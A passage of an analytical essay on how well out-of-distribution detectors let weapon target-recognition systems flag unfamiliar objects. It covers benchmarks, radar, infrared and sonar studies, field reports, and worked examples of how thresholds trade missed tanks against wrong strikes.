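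Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath find this explanation of the paradox implausible because it implies that the process that produced CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, would sometimes produce a house number if it ran for long enough. They think the model wrongly gives high probability to images that should have none. They add that even a small error of this kind can ruin detection in a model that otherwise performs well.

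*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested generative models of different sizes trained on photographs of faces. The models that fitted faces better were not consistently better at detecting unfamiliar images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. If poor fit were the cause of detection failures, a better fit should have improved detection. The paper argues that the probability of an image under the familiar distribution is different from the probability that the image came from a different one.

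They illustrate this with one measurement that follows a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar objects and on 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector with an exactly correct model of familiar objects flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A detector with a badly wrong model, centred far to the left, flags only high values and gets 0.92. If the unfamiliar objects were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the correct model's would still be 0.86. The wrong model is better only for a developer who already knows which side the unfamiliar objects lie on.

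A *likelihood ratio* uses such knowledge by comparing an image's probability under two models, one of familiar images and one of the alternative. In this example it would also get 0.92. Some researchers regard these ratios as a patch for the paradox, but Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend them as a principled method. They are the best possible test when the model of the alternative is right. For a weapon, getting that model right requires a fair idea of what else is on the battlefield.

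Newer methods look for signals other than likelihood. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The method flips a noisy image, computes the model's correction, flips that correction back and compares it with the correction for the unflipped image. The two should closely match if the image is familiar, so a mismatch counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. The researchers report AUROCs that match or exceed those of recent diffusion-based detectors. Their mathematical bounds assume that familiar images look much the same after a flip or rotation. These bounds separate familiar from unfamiliar images only if the unfamiliar ones break that symmetry or make the model's corrections less accurate.

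### What a classifier has no need to learn

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* mainly criticises detectors that compute their scores from the target classifier itself. A network can miss a difference it had no need to learn, such as the harvester's reel. To show this, the researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

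People can tell dogs from cats, so the pixels contain the difference, but training on only airplanes, cats and trucks removed it from the network's features. The minimum distance that Garov and Chaudhuri's positive result requires can therefore exist between two sets of images but not between their features in the network. Garov and Chaudhuri note that separation often does appear in the features of a suitably trained network, but this network's training did not produce it for dogs.

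The researchers then measured how much information larger networks keep. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it an advantage that no real detector has. Even with features from the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 when separating ImageNet images from a difficult set of near-OOD photographs. Calling the remaining error irreducible, as the researchers do, is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier, or one that works from the image itself, might reduce it. But the best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the linear classifier at every network size.

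Much of that shortfall came from features that vary for reasons unrelated to unfamiliarity. In four smaller networks, keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those combinations required the unfamiliar images, and in the network studied closely, the combinations that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

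Logit-based scores also register doubt about the label as unfamiliarity. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and these scores separated them from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network was as confident on unfamiliar images of striped textures as on familiar images, and every logit-based score did about as well as chance at telling the two apart.

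### Hints about what is coming

Developers can give a network some examples of unfamiliar things, and the same researchers tested how much this helps. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unknown". The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A target classifier might similarly learn to reject buses and sheds but still accept harvesters as targets.

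Outlier exposure trains a network to be unsure about a broad collection of other images. It improved the detection of new classes on most test collections, but not on handwritten digits, and it reduced the network's accuracy on known classes in changed conditions by more than 10%. A weapon trained this way might reject more harvesters but also misidentify more tanks in snow.

Methods based on disagreement between networks can get worse at detecting unfamiliar objects when they are given more data of the familiar kind, because the networks' answers become more alike as training data accumulate. With unlimited images of tanks and trucks, all the networks would give the same answer for every image, including images of harvesters. In a test with three classes, detection did get worse as the training set grew.

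### What the benchmarks show

Designers of detectors can reply that these theorems concern worst cases and that detectors work reasonably well on standard tests. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical methods may succeed because real data, and the benchmarks, have helpful properties such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. These properties help a weapon only if the objects it meets also have them, and researchers did not choose the benchmark objects to resemble what a weapon would meet.

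Zhang and colleagues, who built OpenOOD v1.5, compared 40 detection methods on four benchmarks. No method consistently beat the others, and the rankings could differ considerably between data sets. A ministry therefore can't assume that a detector's published rank will hold with its own sensor.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports how well four common scores, including confidence and energy, detected unfamiliar images across 14 networks trained on ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the scores also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average (a measure called FPR95). The paper also notes that plain confidence, the oldest of these scores, is still highly competitive, which suggests that years of work on better formulas have helped less than hoped.

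Earlier results looked better partly because the tests were easy. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) introduced a more realistic test, and the performance of existing detectors quickly approached random guessing as the images became larger and more realistic.

Larger pretrained networks are the most promising improvement. Pretraining on varied data teaches a network distinctions that its final task doesn't require, so a network that has seen farm machinery may keep features that distinguish a harvester. The critics agree that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. Across 54 networks of different sizes and types, they found the gains slow for near OOD inputs, but the largest network they tested dates from 2023. Newer vision and vision-language models may well keep more of these distinctions. If they do, the dog experiment will matter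 less for developers who can start from such a model, but it will still matter for those who must train a small radar network from scratch.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A weapon's classifier needs a way to detect wrong labels, and unfamiliarity is only an indirect sign of one. If an object belongs to a class that is not on the classifier's list, any label it assigns will be wrong. But a known object in changed conditions can seem unfamiliar and still be labelled correctly. In one test, Rainey and colleagues found that a detector flagged 66% of a set of simulated radar images as unfamiliar, although the network classified 98% of the set correctly.

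Consider an invented mission on which the classifier sees 1,000 objects, and a detector that recognises unfamiliarity perfectly.

| Objects | Number | Wrong labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types, familiar conditions | 900 | 45 | 0 |
| Known types, changed conditions | 60 | 12 | 60 |
| New classes | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Despite its perfect AUROC, the detector catches only 52 of the 97 errors. It misses the other 45 because nothing about those images is unfamiliar. It flags 100 objects in total, so it also stops the weapon from using 48 correct labels.

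This partly weakens the "wrong question" argument. Its proponents count it as a failure when a confidence score flags a familiar but ambiguous image. In a weapon, the designers may want that flag, since an image that fits both a tank and a bulldozer is a good reason to hold fire. The proponents' complaint about confident answers to unfamiliar objects still holds, because in those cases the object is unfamiliar and the answer is wrong.

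Coping with changed conditions also conflicts with reporting them. Engineers design networks to give the same answer when an object moves across the image or the lighting changes. The better they succeed, the less the network's output can indicate that conditions have changed. Developers who want both would have to get the warning from something other than the classifier's output, such as a separate check on image brightness or noise.

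### A weapon with a narrow, known setting

The negative theorems concern a single algorithm that must succeed across a very wide set of situations, so they don't rule out a detector that works well for one sensor in one valley. Fang and colleagues show that, with a finite number of familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a condition they call *compatibility* holds. Compatibility requires that, for each familiar distribution, a single detector can come close to the best possible result both on familiar images and on every unfamiliar distribution in the set. This condition is easier to satisfy when there are fewer things the weapon might meet.

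Limits on a weapon's use help developers establish what is familiar. If the weapon operates only in clear weather, at one radar angle and against one type of tank, the familiar images fill a smaller region, and developers can cover it more densely with training images. In Garov and Chaudhuri's results, limiting the region's size also allows developers to work out in advance how many training images they need, provided there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

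How different unfamiliar objects look from the target depends on the area. At sea, far from shipping lanes, almost everything else may look clearly different from the target. In a farming valley, some machines may look much like armoured vehicles through a coarse sensor. A ministry could survey the valley, collect images of every machine there and test the detector on them. It could also add the images to the training data as named classes, but the machines would then no longer be unfamiliar.

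Such a survey replaces a mathematical assumption with an observation, but the observation goes out of date. Refugees may arrive in vehicles that were not there before, and fighting produces wrecks and improvised repairs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because they face average cases, but an opponent who learns what a detector misses has good reason to present it with those cases more often than they would otherwise occur.

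## What tests on radar, infrared and sonar data show

Most of the detection methods described so far come from research on photographs. Zhou and colleagues caution that these methods don't always transfer directly to radar, because a radar image records how an object scatters microwaves and can look very different from a photograph of it.

Researchers usually test the methods on such sensors by leaving some types of vehicle or ship out of the training data, then measuring how well a detector separates those types from the ones it was trained on. In these tests, some detectors did no better than guessing. The highest AUROC was 0.95, and it depended on real training images from the same collection as the test images. Changes in conditions, especially in viewing angle, have caused at least as much trouble as new types of target.

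### The Air Force test

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program started with data from one sensor, which viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

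His second remark could mean two things. If the program's average confidence was 0.90, its average confidence in its wrong labels was at least 0.87, because the correct labels, a quarter of the total, could contribute at most 0.25 to the overall average. If he meant that the program was highly confident in 90 of every 100 labels, at least 65 of those 90 were wrong. Either way, the program was highly confident in many of its wrong labels.

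Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The missiles were a known type of target under changed conditions, so the right training images might have prevented the errors. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and the article doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't mention an OOD detector, so the test doesn't show whether one would have flagged the new images.

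In 2026, Shaya isolated the effect of the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down, by varying it while keeping the number of training images fixed. He used a modern network and radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. Networks trained at a single angle correctly labelled 83% to 89% of new images taken at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. A plausible reason for the drop, which Shaya did not test, is that a vehicle's shadow and brightest reflections change with the angle.

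The results might be better with more images at every angle. Makers of driverless cars can usually collect more, but pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians, according to Defense One. An armed force may also have many images from overhead and very few from other angles.

### What the public collections contain

Researchers outside government have even less data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies on radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR, the US collection from the 1990s. It has about 14,600 images, and most of the public ones were taken at one grassy location, at depression angles of 15 or 17 degrees.

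Liu, Li and colleagues spent nearly two years building a much larger replacement, which is the collection Shaya used. It has about 97,000 distinct images covering five scenes and four depression angles. But they collected most of the images at night, in light wind and without rain, so the collection covers only a small part of the weather a weapon might encounter.

Neither collection can show whether a detector would flag a civilian truck parked beside a military one, because the newer one contains only civilian vehicles and MSTAR contains almost only military ones. A tester could combine them, but different radars took the images at different resolutions, so a detector might tell the trucks apart by image quality alone.

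This is a serious gap, because many unfamiliar objects around a military target are near OOD. A civilian truck may have much the same cab, wheels and load bed as a military one. The same difficulty arises with civilian photographs. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) notes that an aircraft variant absent from the training data can look like a C-47, an old transport plane.

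Another problem is that a network can identify many vehicles from the background alone. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining border of ground. It identified 73.3% of the vehicles, compared with 10% for guessing. In the newer collection, a network that saw only the background identified 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing.

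If the ground around each type of vehicle differs slightly, an OOD detector can flag a vehicle left out of training by its surroundings, which could make the detector look better than it is. On a battlefield, a harvester and a tank may stand in the same field, so the detector could not use the ground to tell them apart. None of the studies below tested for this.

Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the experiment with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and it relied more on the background than a network pretrained on photographs did. It identified 79.2% of the MSTAR vehicles from the background alone. When he trained it on complete images from simple scenes and tested it on cluttered ones, it labelled only 16.8% correctly. Larger pretrained networks may still be the best hope for detection.

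Good results on MSTAR may not carry over to other radar data either. *Patch distribution modeling framework adaptive cosine estimator (PaDiM-ACE) for anomaly detection* (Ibarra and Peeples, 2025) compares four methods on the simpler task of telling whether an image contains any object. Their AUROCs were 0.85 to nearly 1.00 on MSTAR, but only 0.51 to 0.69 on ship images. The method that scored highest on MSTAR scored lowest on the ship images.

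### Infrared images of vehicles

*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (2025) is one of the few studies to include both military and civilian vehicles. It used mid-wave infrared images that the US Army released for research on target recognition. They show 11 types, including a T-72 tank, a pickup and an SUV.

The method adds a second network, trained on the same known vehicles as the classifier, so training needs no unfamiliar images. This network scores how well an image fits the class the classifier chose. The method multiplies that score by the classifier's confidence and rejects the image if the product is too low. The researchers divided the vehicles into known and unknown types in three ways.

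| Known types | Unknown types | AUROC | Accuracy on known types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military types | T-72, anti-aircraft vehicle, pickup, SUV | 0.90 | 83% |
| Five tracked types | Six wheeled types | 0.79 | 79% |
| Six wheeled types | Five tracked types | 0.87 | 70% |

The detector's AUROC of 0.79 means that it ranks about one in five pairs of known and unknown vehicles in the wrong order. Three other methods did worse on the second and third splits, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.80. The method that scored 0.45 did worse on that split than guessing, which would score 0.5.

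On the first split, the more accurate of two network designs was worse at detecting unfamiliar objects. Changing the design raised accuracy from 82.9% to 83.8% but lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.82.

For a weapon, the most important result would be how often the system accepts the pickup or the SUV as a military vehicle. The first split doesn't measure this separately, because its AUROC combines them with a tank and an anti-aircraft vehicle. The third split includes both civilian vehicles among the known types, so it doesn't test whether the system rejects them as unknown. The researchers also shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes detail that might separate similar vehicles, so a system that kept the full image might do better.

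### Training on simulated radar images

Real radar images are expensive, so developers often train on simulated ones, which are made by calculating how radar waves would bounce off a three-dimensional model. SAMPLE is a public collection that pairs simulated images with real ones from MSTAR, and SAMPLE+ adds more MSTAR vehicles. Researchers have tried several detectors on SAMPLE+, including one from 2024 based on Gaussian mixtures. A Gaussian mixture describes familiar data with several overlapping bell curves, so it can fit irregular clusters that a single curve fits poorly.

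Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, used SAMPLE+ to study *confusers*, vehicles that the system should reject instead of labelling as targets. They trained networks to identify ten types of target and reject three types of confuser, then tested the networks on real images that included other confusers that were not in the training data.

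The detector's score is the magnitude of the network's feature vector. Training increases this magnitude for targets and pushes it towards zero for the three known confusers, with the aim that new confusers will also score low. Flynn and colleagues tested single networks and ensembles of 25. They trained some on simulated images alone and others on simulated images plus 250 real ones.

| Networks | Real training images | AUROC | Accuracy on targets, without rejection | Overall accuracy, with rejection |
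|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 43% | 41% |
| 25 | 0 | 0.80 | 35% | 32% |
| 1 | 250 | 0.91 | 86% | 71% |
| 25 | 250 | 0.95 | 92% | 74% |

Including real images in the training data made much more difference than combining 25 networks into an ensemble. When the training images were all simulated, the ensemble made the labels worse, since all the networks had learned from the same imperfect simulations. With 250 real images, the ensemble improved both labelling and detection.

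Even the ensemble with the best AUROC labelled only 74% of all test images correctly when rejection was included, compared with 92% of the targets when it did not have to reject anything. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of the loss to confusers that the system accepted as one of two target types. They chose the threshold from a curve that compares confusers with targets, and a weapon's developers could not draw that curve for vehicles they had never seen.

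The 250 real images came from the same collection as the test images. An armed force might be able to get that many radar images of an enemy's vehicles, but they probably wouldn't match both the angles and the ground its weapon will encounter.

Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, tested how well unknown targets can be detected when very few labelled images are available for training. He pretrained a network on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, mostly of ships. He then trained a classifier on seven of MSTAR's ten vehicle types and used the other three as unknowns, repeating the experiment with different random choices. AUROC for the left-out vehicles was 0.82 with 25 labelled images per type and 0.54 with one.

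Inkawhich also tried outlier exposure, using the pretraining images as examples of the unfamiliar. With 25 images per type, it gave these results:

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC without outlier exposure | AUROC with it |
|---|---|---|
| Left-out MSTAR vehicles | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Simulated vehicles | 0.53 to 0.68 | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Random noise | 0.21 | 0.995 |

Without outlier exposure, the detector usually ranked handwritten digits as more familiar than the vehicles it was trained on. Adding ships to the training as outlier examples almost completely fixed this failure but barely improved the detection of other military vehicles. A developer who tested only on noise and digits would have greatly overestimated how much the extra training helped with unfamiliar objects that resemble the training vehicles.

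### Ships in sonar recordings and satellite images

Passive sonar identifies ships by the sounds they make. In *Novelty Detection in Underwater Acoustic Environments for Maritime Surveillance*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined ODIN with Monte Carlo dropout to detect unfamiliar ships. This produces a set of softmax values for each recording, and a score measures how far that set is from those typical of known ships.

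Tests of the combined method on DeepShip used recordings of cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs. Each test left out one type and trained the classifier on the other three. The combined method's average AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.71 for both ODIN alone and plain confidence. On ShipsEar, a smaller collection, its average was only 0.60, though still higher than that of the other methods.

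A usable threshold would be hard to find, because a detector set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ships in DeepShip would also flag 77% of the familiar ones on average. (The study reports this as FPR95, with the unfamiliar ships as the positive cases.) A navy using that threshold would have to check most of the ships its classifier was trained to recognise.

Kim and colleagues explain that depth, temperature and background noise can distort the sound of a known ship until it resembles an unknown one. They did not test a classifier on the same types of ship in different waters, but suggest doing so in future work. DeepShip has no warships, so the tests don't show whether the method could tell a new type of warship from the ones it was trained on.

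Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, report more encouraging results for classifying ships in satellite photographs. They found that two newer detectors were both better than OpenMax at identifying unknown images. However, their classifier separated ships from clutter, a much coarser task than telling a warship from a merchant ship of similar size.

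### Flags on correct labels

Rainey and colleagues, whose detector flagged many simulated images that the network had labelled correctly, also tested it on real images. The researchers, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, trained 50 networks of the same design on simulated radar images with heavy noise added. The networks differed only in their random starting values. For four of them, the researchers compared the labels with the flags from a nearest-neighbour detector. The table shows results for the least and most accurate of the four on 1,345 real MSTAR images, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

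| | Less accurate network | More accurate network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, flagged | 194 | 96 |
| Wrong labels, not flagged | 223 | 76 |
| Correct labels, flagged | 212 | 336 |
| Correct labels, not flagged | 716 | 837 |

Both networks were more likely to have mislabelled the images that the detector flagged than the ones it didn't. But the detector missed more than half of the first network's errors, and the second network had correctly labelled more than three-quarters of the images flagged for it.

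At a steeper angle, the detector's flags gave almost no indication of how accurate a network was. Rainey and colleagues used 114 real images of two known vehicle types at an elevation of about 30 degrees, roughly twice as steep as in training. The first network labelled 26% of these images correctly and the second 81%, but the detector flagged 88% of them for the first network and 96% for the second.

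Across all 50 networks, accuracy on these steeper-angle images ranged from 11% to 96%. The sample is small, but it suggests that a retrained classifier may handle a new angle worse than the previous version did.

The detector flagged every photograph of household objects and every image of random noise. This shows that the software works, but these cases were easy, and a radar seeker does not record photographs.

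Inkawhich trained his classifier on vehicles seen at a depression angle of 17 degrees. When he showed it known vehicles at 30 degrees, their scores overlapped heavily with those of vehicles left out of training. A threshold strict enough to reject most unknown vehicles would also have rejected most of the known ones at the new angle, while a looser threshold would have accepted both. He concluded that his design could not both detect new vehicles reliably and perform well at new angles.

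Changes of angle may have a simpler solution that needs no OOD detector. A radar's operators usually know the angle at which it took an image. Shaya proposes comparing that angle with the angles of the training images available for each vehicle type, and deferring to an analyst when the gap is too large. A similar check might have stopped the Air Force program, trained on oblique images, from labelling near-vertical ones.

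Such a check is most needed when only some vehicle types lack training images at the new angle. In Shaya's tests with a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those types was 9.0%, against 22.4% when every type lacked images at that angle. The network still labelled 69% of the other vehicles correctly, so a user might think it could handle the angle. With a 15-degree gap, the missing images made little difference.

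An angle check can't detect a new class, because a harvester seen from a familiar angle would pass it. It also can't detect snow, mud or damage, which change how a vehicle looks without changing the angle.

### Evidence from the field

Militaries seldom publish their recognition errors, so outsiders rely largely on press reports and leaked or second-hand figures. In March 2026, Air Force Times quoted Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, as saying that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is evidence that automatic targeting misses targets, which makes a weapon less effective, but not that it labels civilian objects as military ones.

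The same report gives figures for Maven, a US military system that combines images and other intelligence to help select targets. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. The figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they may not describe the current system. They support the laboratory finding that changed conditions greatly reduce accuracy, but they don't include the system's confidence or how many errors it flagged.

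An opponent may also deliberately present misleading inputs, which the laboratory tests above did not include.

On the first day of the US-Iran war in 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Members of Congress asked whether AI had identified the school as a target. Former military officials blamed people who had left outdated information in the targeting data, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also points to failures in the military's databases. If the missile was sent to old coordinates, as these accounts suggest, a detector of unfamiliar images would not have prevented the strike.

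## How many errors would go unflagged

A worked example can show how many unfamiliar objects a detector would let through, even without field data. A ministry can measure the detector's miss rate on test images, but the number of unfamiliar objects depends on where and when the ministry uses the weapon.

### The same detector in two places

Suppose a weapon searches a stretch of desert and detects 1,000 objects, of which 50 belong to types missing from its class list. The threshold accepts 95% of familiar objects and, because the detector's FPR95 is 40%, 40% of unfamiliar ones. Common detection scores do worse on ImageNet, with an average FPR95 of over 60%. The weapon then searches farmland with the same detector and threshold, and 200 of the 1,000 objects it detects there are unfamiliar.

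| | Desert | Farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects accepted | 902.5 | 760 |
| Unfamiliar objects accepted | 20 | 80 |
| Unfamiliar share of accepted objects | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| Familiar objects flagged | 47.5 | 40 |
| Unfamiliar objects flagged | 30 | 120 |

The unflagged share is more than four times as high in farmland as in the desert, even though the detector's AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both places, because neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar objects are. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) uses another measure, "detection error". This is the lowest average of the two error rates that any threshold achieves, with both rates weighted equally, as if half of all inputs were unfamiliar. At the threshold used here, the equally weighted average would be 22.5%, but the detector is actually wrong on 6.75% of inputs in the desert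 and 12% in farmland.

The weapon could attack only objects labelled as targets. Suppose tanks are the only permitted target, 40 of the familiar objects in each place are tanks, and the classifier labels every familiar object correctly but calls a quarter of the unfamiliar ones tanks. In the desert, the weapon could attack 38 real tanks and 5 other objects, so about one potential strike in nine would be wrong. In farmland, it could attack 38 tanks and 20 other objects, so about one in three would be wrong. The 2.2% and 9.5% are much lower because they cover all accepted objects, most of which the weapon would never attack.

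Real classifiers also mislabel familiar objects. If this one mistook just 1% of the familiar non-tanks it accepts in the desert for tanks, that would add about nine wrong targets, more than the five from unfamiliar objects. A better OOD detector would prevent few of those nine errors.

Errors can also go unflagged when familiar types of item appear more or less often than they did in the training data. In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carol Kuntz (2025) imagines soldiers labelling images of everyday items that guerrillas might also use. These soldiers were sent first to the worst-infiltrated villages, so they label many items as suspect. A classifier trained on their labels would tend to mark too many items as suspect in a village with very little infiltration. Every item there may be of a familiar kind, so a detector that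 looks at one image at a time might flag none of them.

The 40% miss rate may not stay fixed either. *In or Out?* (2023) describes an averaged AUROC that gives every unfamiliar class equal weight, however common each is in the field. Suppose a detector misses 10% of buses and 70% of combine harvesters. With equal weights, its miss rate is 40%. But if the unfamiliar objects in farmland are 160 harvesters and 40 buses, it misses 116 of the 200, rather than the 80 expected from a 40% miss rate.

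### What a stricter threshold costs

The next table shows how many real tanks a stricter threshold would reject in the desert search. It assumes that the detector's scores for familiar and unfamiliar objects follow bell curves of equal width, and that the classifier still labels a quarter of the accepted unfamiliar objects as tanks.

| Familiar objects accepted | Unfamiliar objects accepted (of 50) | Wrongly accepted as tanks | Familiar objects flagged (of 950) | Real tanks flagged (of 40) |
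|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 33 | 8.3 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 20 | 5.0 | 48 | 2 |
| 90% | 13 | 3.4 | 95 | 4 |
| 80% | 7 | 1.8 | 190 | 8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.4 | 475 | 20 |

Each further reduction misses more real tanks for every wrong target it removes. The ratio is about 1.2 to one when going from 95% to 90%, and about eight to one when going from 80% to 50%. By the same reasoning as in Chow's rule, a user who thinks a wrong strike is only as bad as one missed tank should stay near 95%, while a user who thinks it is as bad as twenty missed tanks should accept even the 50% setting.

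Air defence planners have faced a similar choice for decades. In an example from *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, Ralston (1999) combines four sources of evidence about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, including a visual sighting and an electronic identification query. The sources can give 54 combinations of readings, and for each he calculates how many times likelier it is to come from a hostile aircraft than from a friendly one. He starts with a rule that never declares an aircraft hostile, then adds combinations that the rule will treat as hostile, one at a time, beginning with the highest ratio. This leaves 55 rules worth considering out of about 10^16. Any other rule that correctly identifies more hostile aircraft than one of these also declares more friendly aircraft hostile.

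Choosing among the 55 requires an estimate of how many friendly and hostile aircraft to expect, and a measure of how harmful each kind of error is. If both errors are equally harmful and 90% of aircraft are friendly, an aircraft should be declared hostile only if a hostile aircraft is more than nine times as likely as a friendly one to produce the readings. If 99% are friendly, it should be more than 99 times as likely. The best threshold therefore changes from place to place even if the sensors perform identically. Ralston's method also requires figures for how often each kind of aircraft produces each combination of readings, and these don't exist for an object that nobody has sampled.

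Some designers set limits on errors instead of assigning them numerical penalties. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, chooses sensors and thresholds this way, and finds that performance depends on how common each type of object is, as well as on the permitted error and rejection rates. Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, extends the method to classes the system was never trained on. In some of his tests, 25% of the possible threshold settings met the user's limits for one classifier, but only 1% did for another. With so few workable settings, a small change in conditions could easily leave none that meet the limits.

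There may also be no threshold that meets both limits. Suppose the user of the desert weapon wants at most two wrong tank labels per 1,000 objects and at least 90% of real tanks accepted. A threshold that accepts 90% of the tanks allows 3.4 wrong labels per 1,000 objects, and any stricter threshold rejects more than 10% of the tanks. The user would have to relax a limit, find a better detector or not use the weapon there.

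*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on systems that act over many time steps. In its harder tests, a detector could separate normal from abnormal conditions well and still be slow to cross its alarm threshold. A munition might strike an object before such a detector raised an alarm.

### Why users may loosen the threshold

In the desert example, 48 of the 78 flags are for familiar objects. If only 10 of the 1,000 objects were unfamiliar, the detector would raise about 56 flags, only 6 of them for unfamiliar objects. About nine in ten flags would then be needless, even though the detector was working exactly as specified.

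Loosening the threshold from 95% to 99% in the desert cuts the needless flags from 48 to 10, which the user would notice at once. It also raises the number of objects wrongly accepted as tanks from 5 to about 8, but nothing marks those errors, so the user may never notice them. A user who learns only from experience will therefore tend to conclude that the looser setting is better. The work of handling flags gives operators another reason to prefer it. Ignoring the flag altogether would leave between 12 and 13 unfamiliar objects labelled as tanks.

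Kuntz wants commanders to be able to adjust how much confidence a targeting algorithm needs before it counts an object as a target. In her example, a commander raises the required level when students from a civilian school visit an isolated military base. Raising it would not separate a harvester from a tank if the algorithm gave both the same confidence. Commanders could also lower the level, which she thinks may be acceptable where they are sure that everything present is military. They would need other intelligence to be sure of that, since the classifier can't be relied on to flag a civilian vehicle that arrives.

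### What a test without misses can establish

A detector that catches every unfamiliar object in a test may still miss some later. Surgeons face an equivalent problem when estimating the risk of a complication they have not yet seen, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give them a rule for it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n when n is over 30.

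If testers run 300 independent trials without a miss, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true miss rate is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a result would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. To lower the limit to 0.1%, testers would need 3,000 trials without a miss.

The detectors described so far perform much worse than this on objects that resemble their training classes. If a detector missed about 120 of 300 unfamiliar objects in the test, or 40%, the estimate of its true miss rate would range from roughly 34% to 46%. That is precise enough for most decisions, provided the test objects are like the ones the weapon will encounter.

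The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange with vehicles. Suppose testers take 30 images of each of ten unfamiliar types of machine, and the detector flags all 300. If the detector tends to either catch or miss all the images of a given type, the test amounts to ten trials. At the same level of confidence, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a detector that misses up to 26% of types. That figure also assumes that the testers drew the ten types at random from everything the weapon might encounter, but in practice they would use the machines they could get.

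Testing a detector on 3,000 images of cars and buses would leave its miss rate on farm machinery unknown. Similarly, a surgeon who has done 300 operations on young patients without a complication has learned little about the risk to patients of eighty. Operating on more young patients would lower the calculated upper limit on the risk, but that limit still wouldn't apply to older patients.

If developers adjust a detector until it catches all 300 images, the result no longer gives an upper limit on its miss rate for new images. Hodge and colleagues recommend keeping verification data away from the developers and having independent testers do the checking. Testers also need to run a new test when the classifier is updated, because a detector that relies on the classifier's features may behave differently once they change. Corso and colleagues likewise write that if a system continues to learn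 in use, testers must reassess it after every change unless the learning process itself comes with a guarantee.

### Predicting accuracy on a future battlefield

Kuntz, who worked in the US Department of Defense for more than 30 years, thinks US forces urgently need AI to deter China and Russia. But she argues that the department lacks the tools to predict how accurate that AI will be. She says some individual programmes have excellent measures, but she found no sign of any that work across the department.

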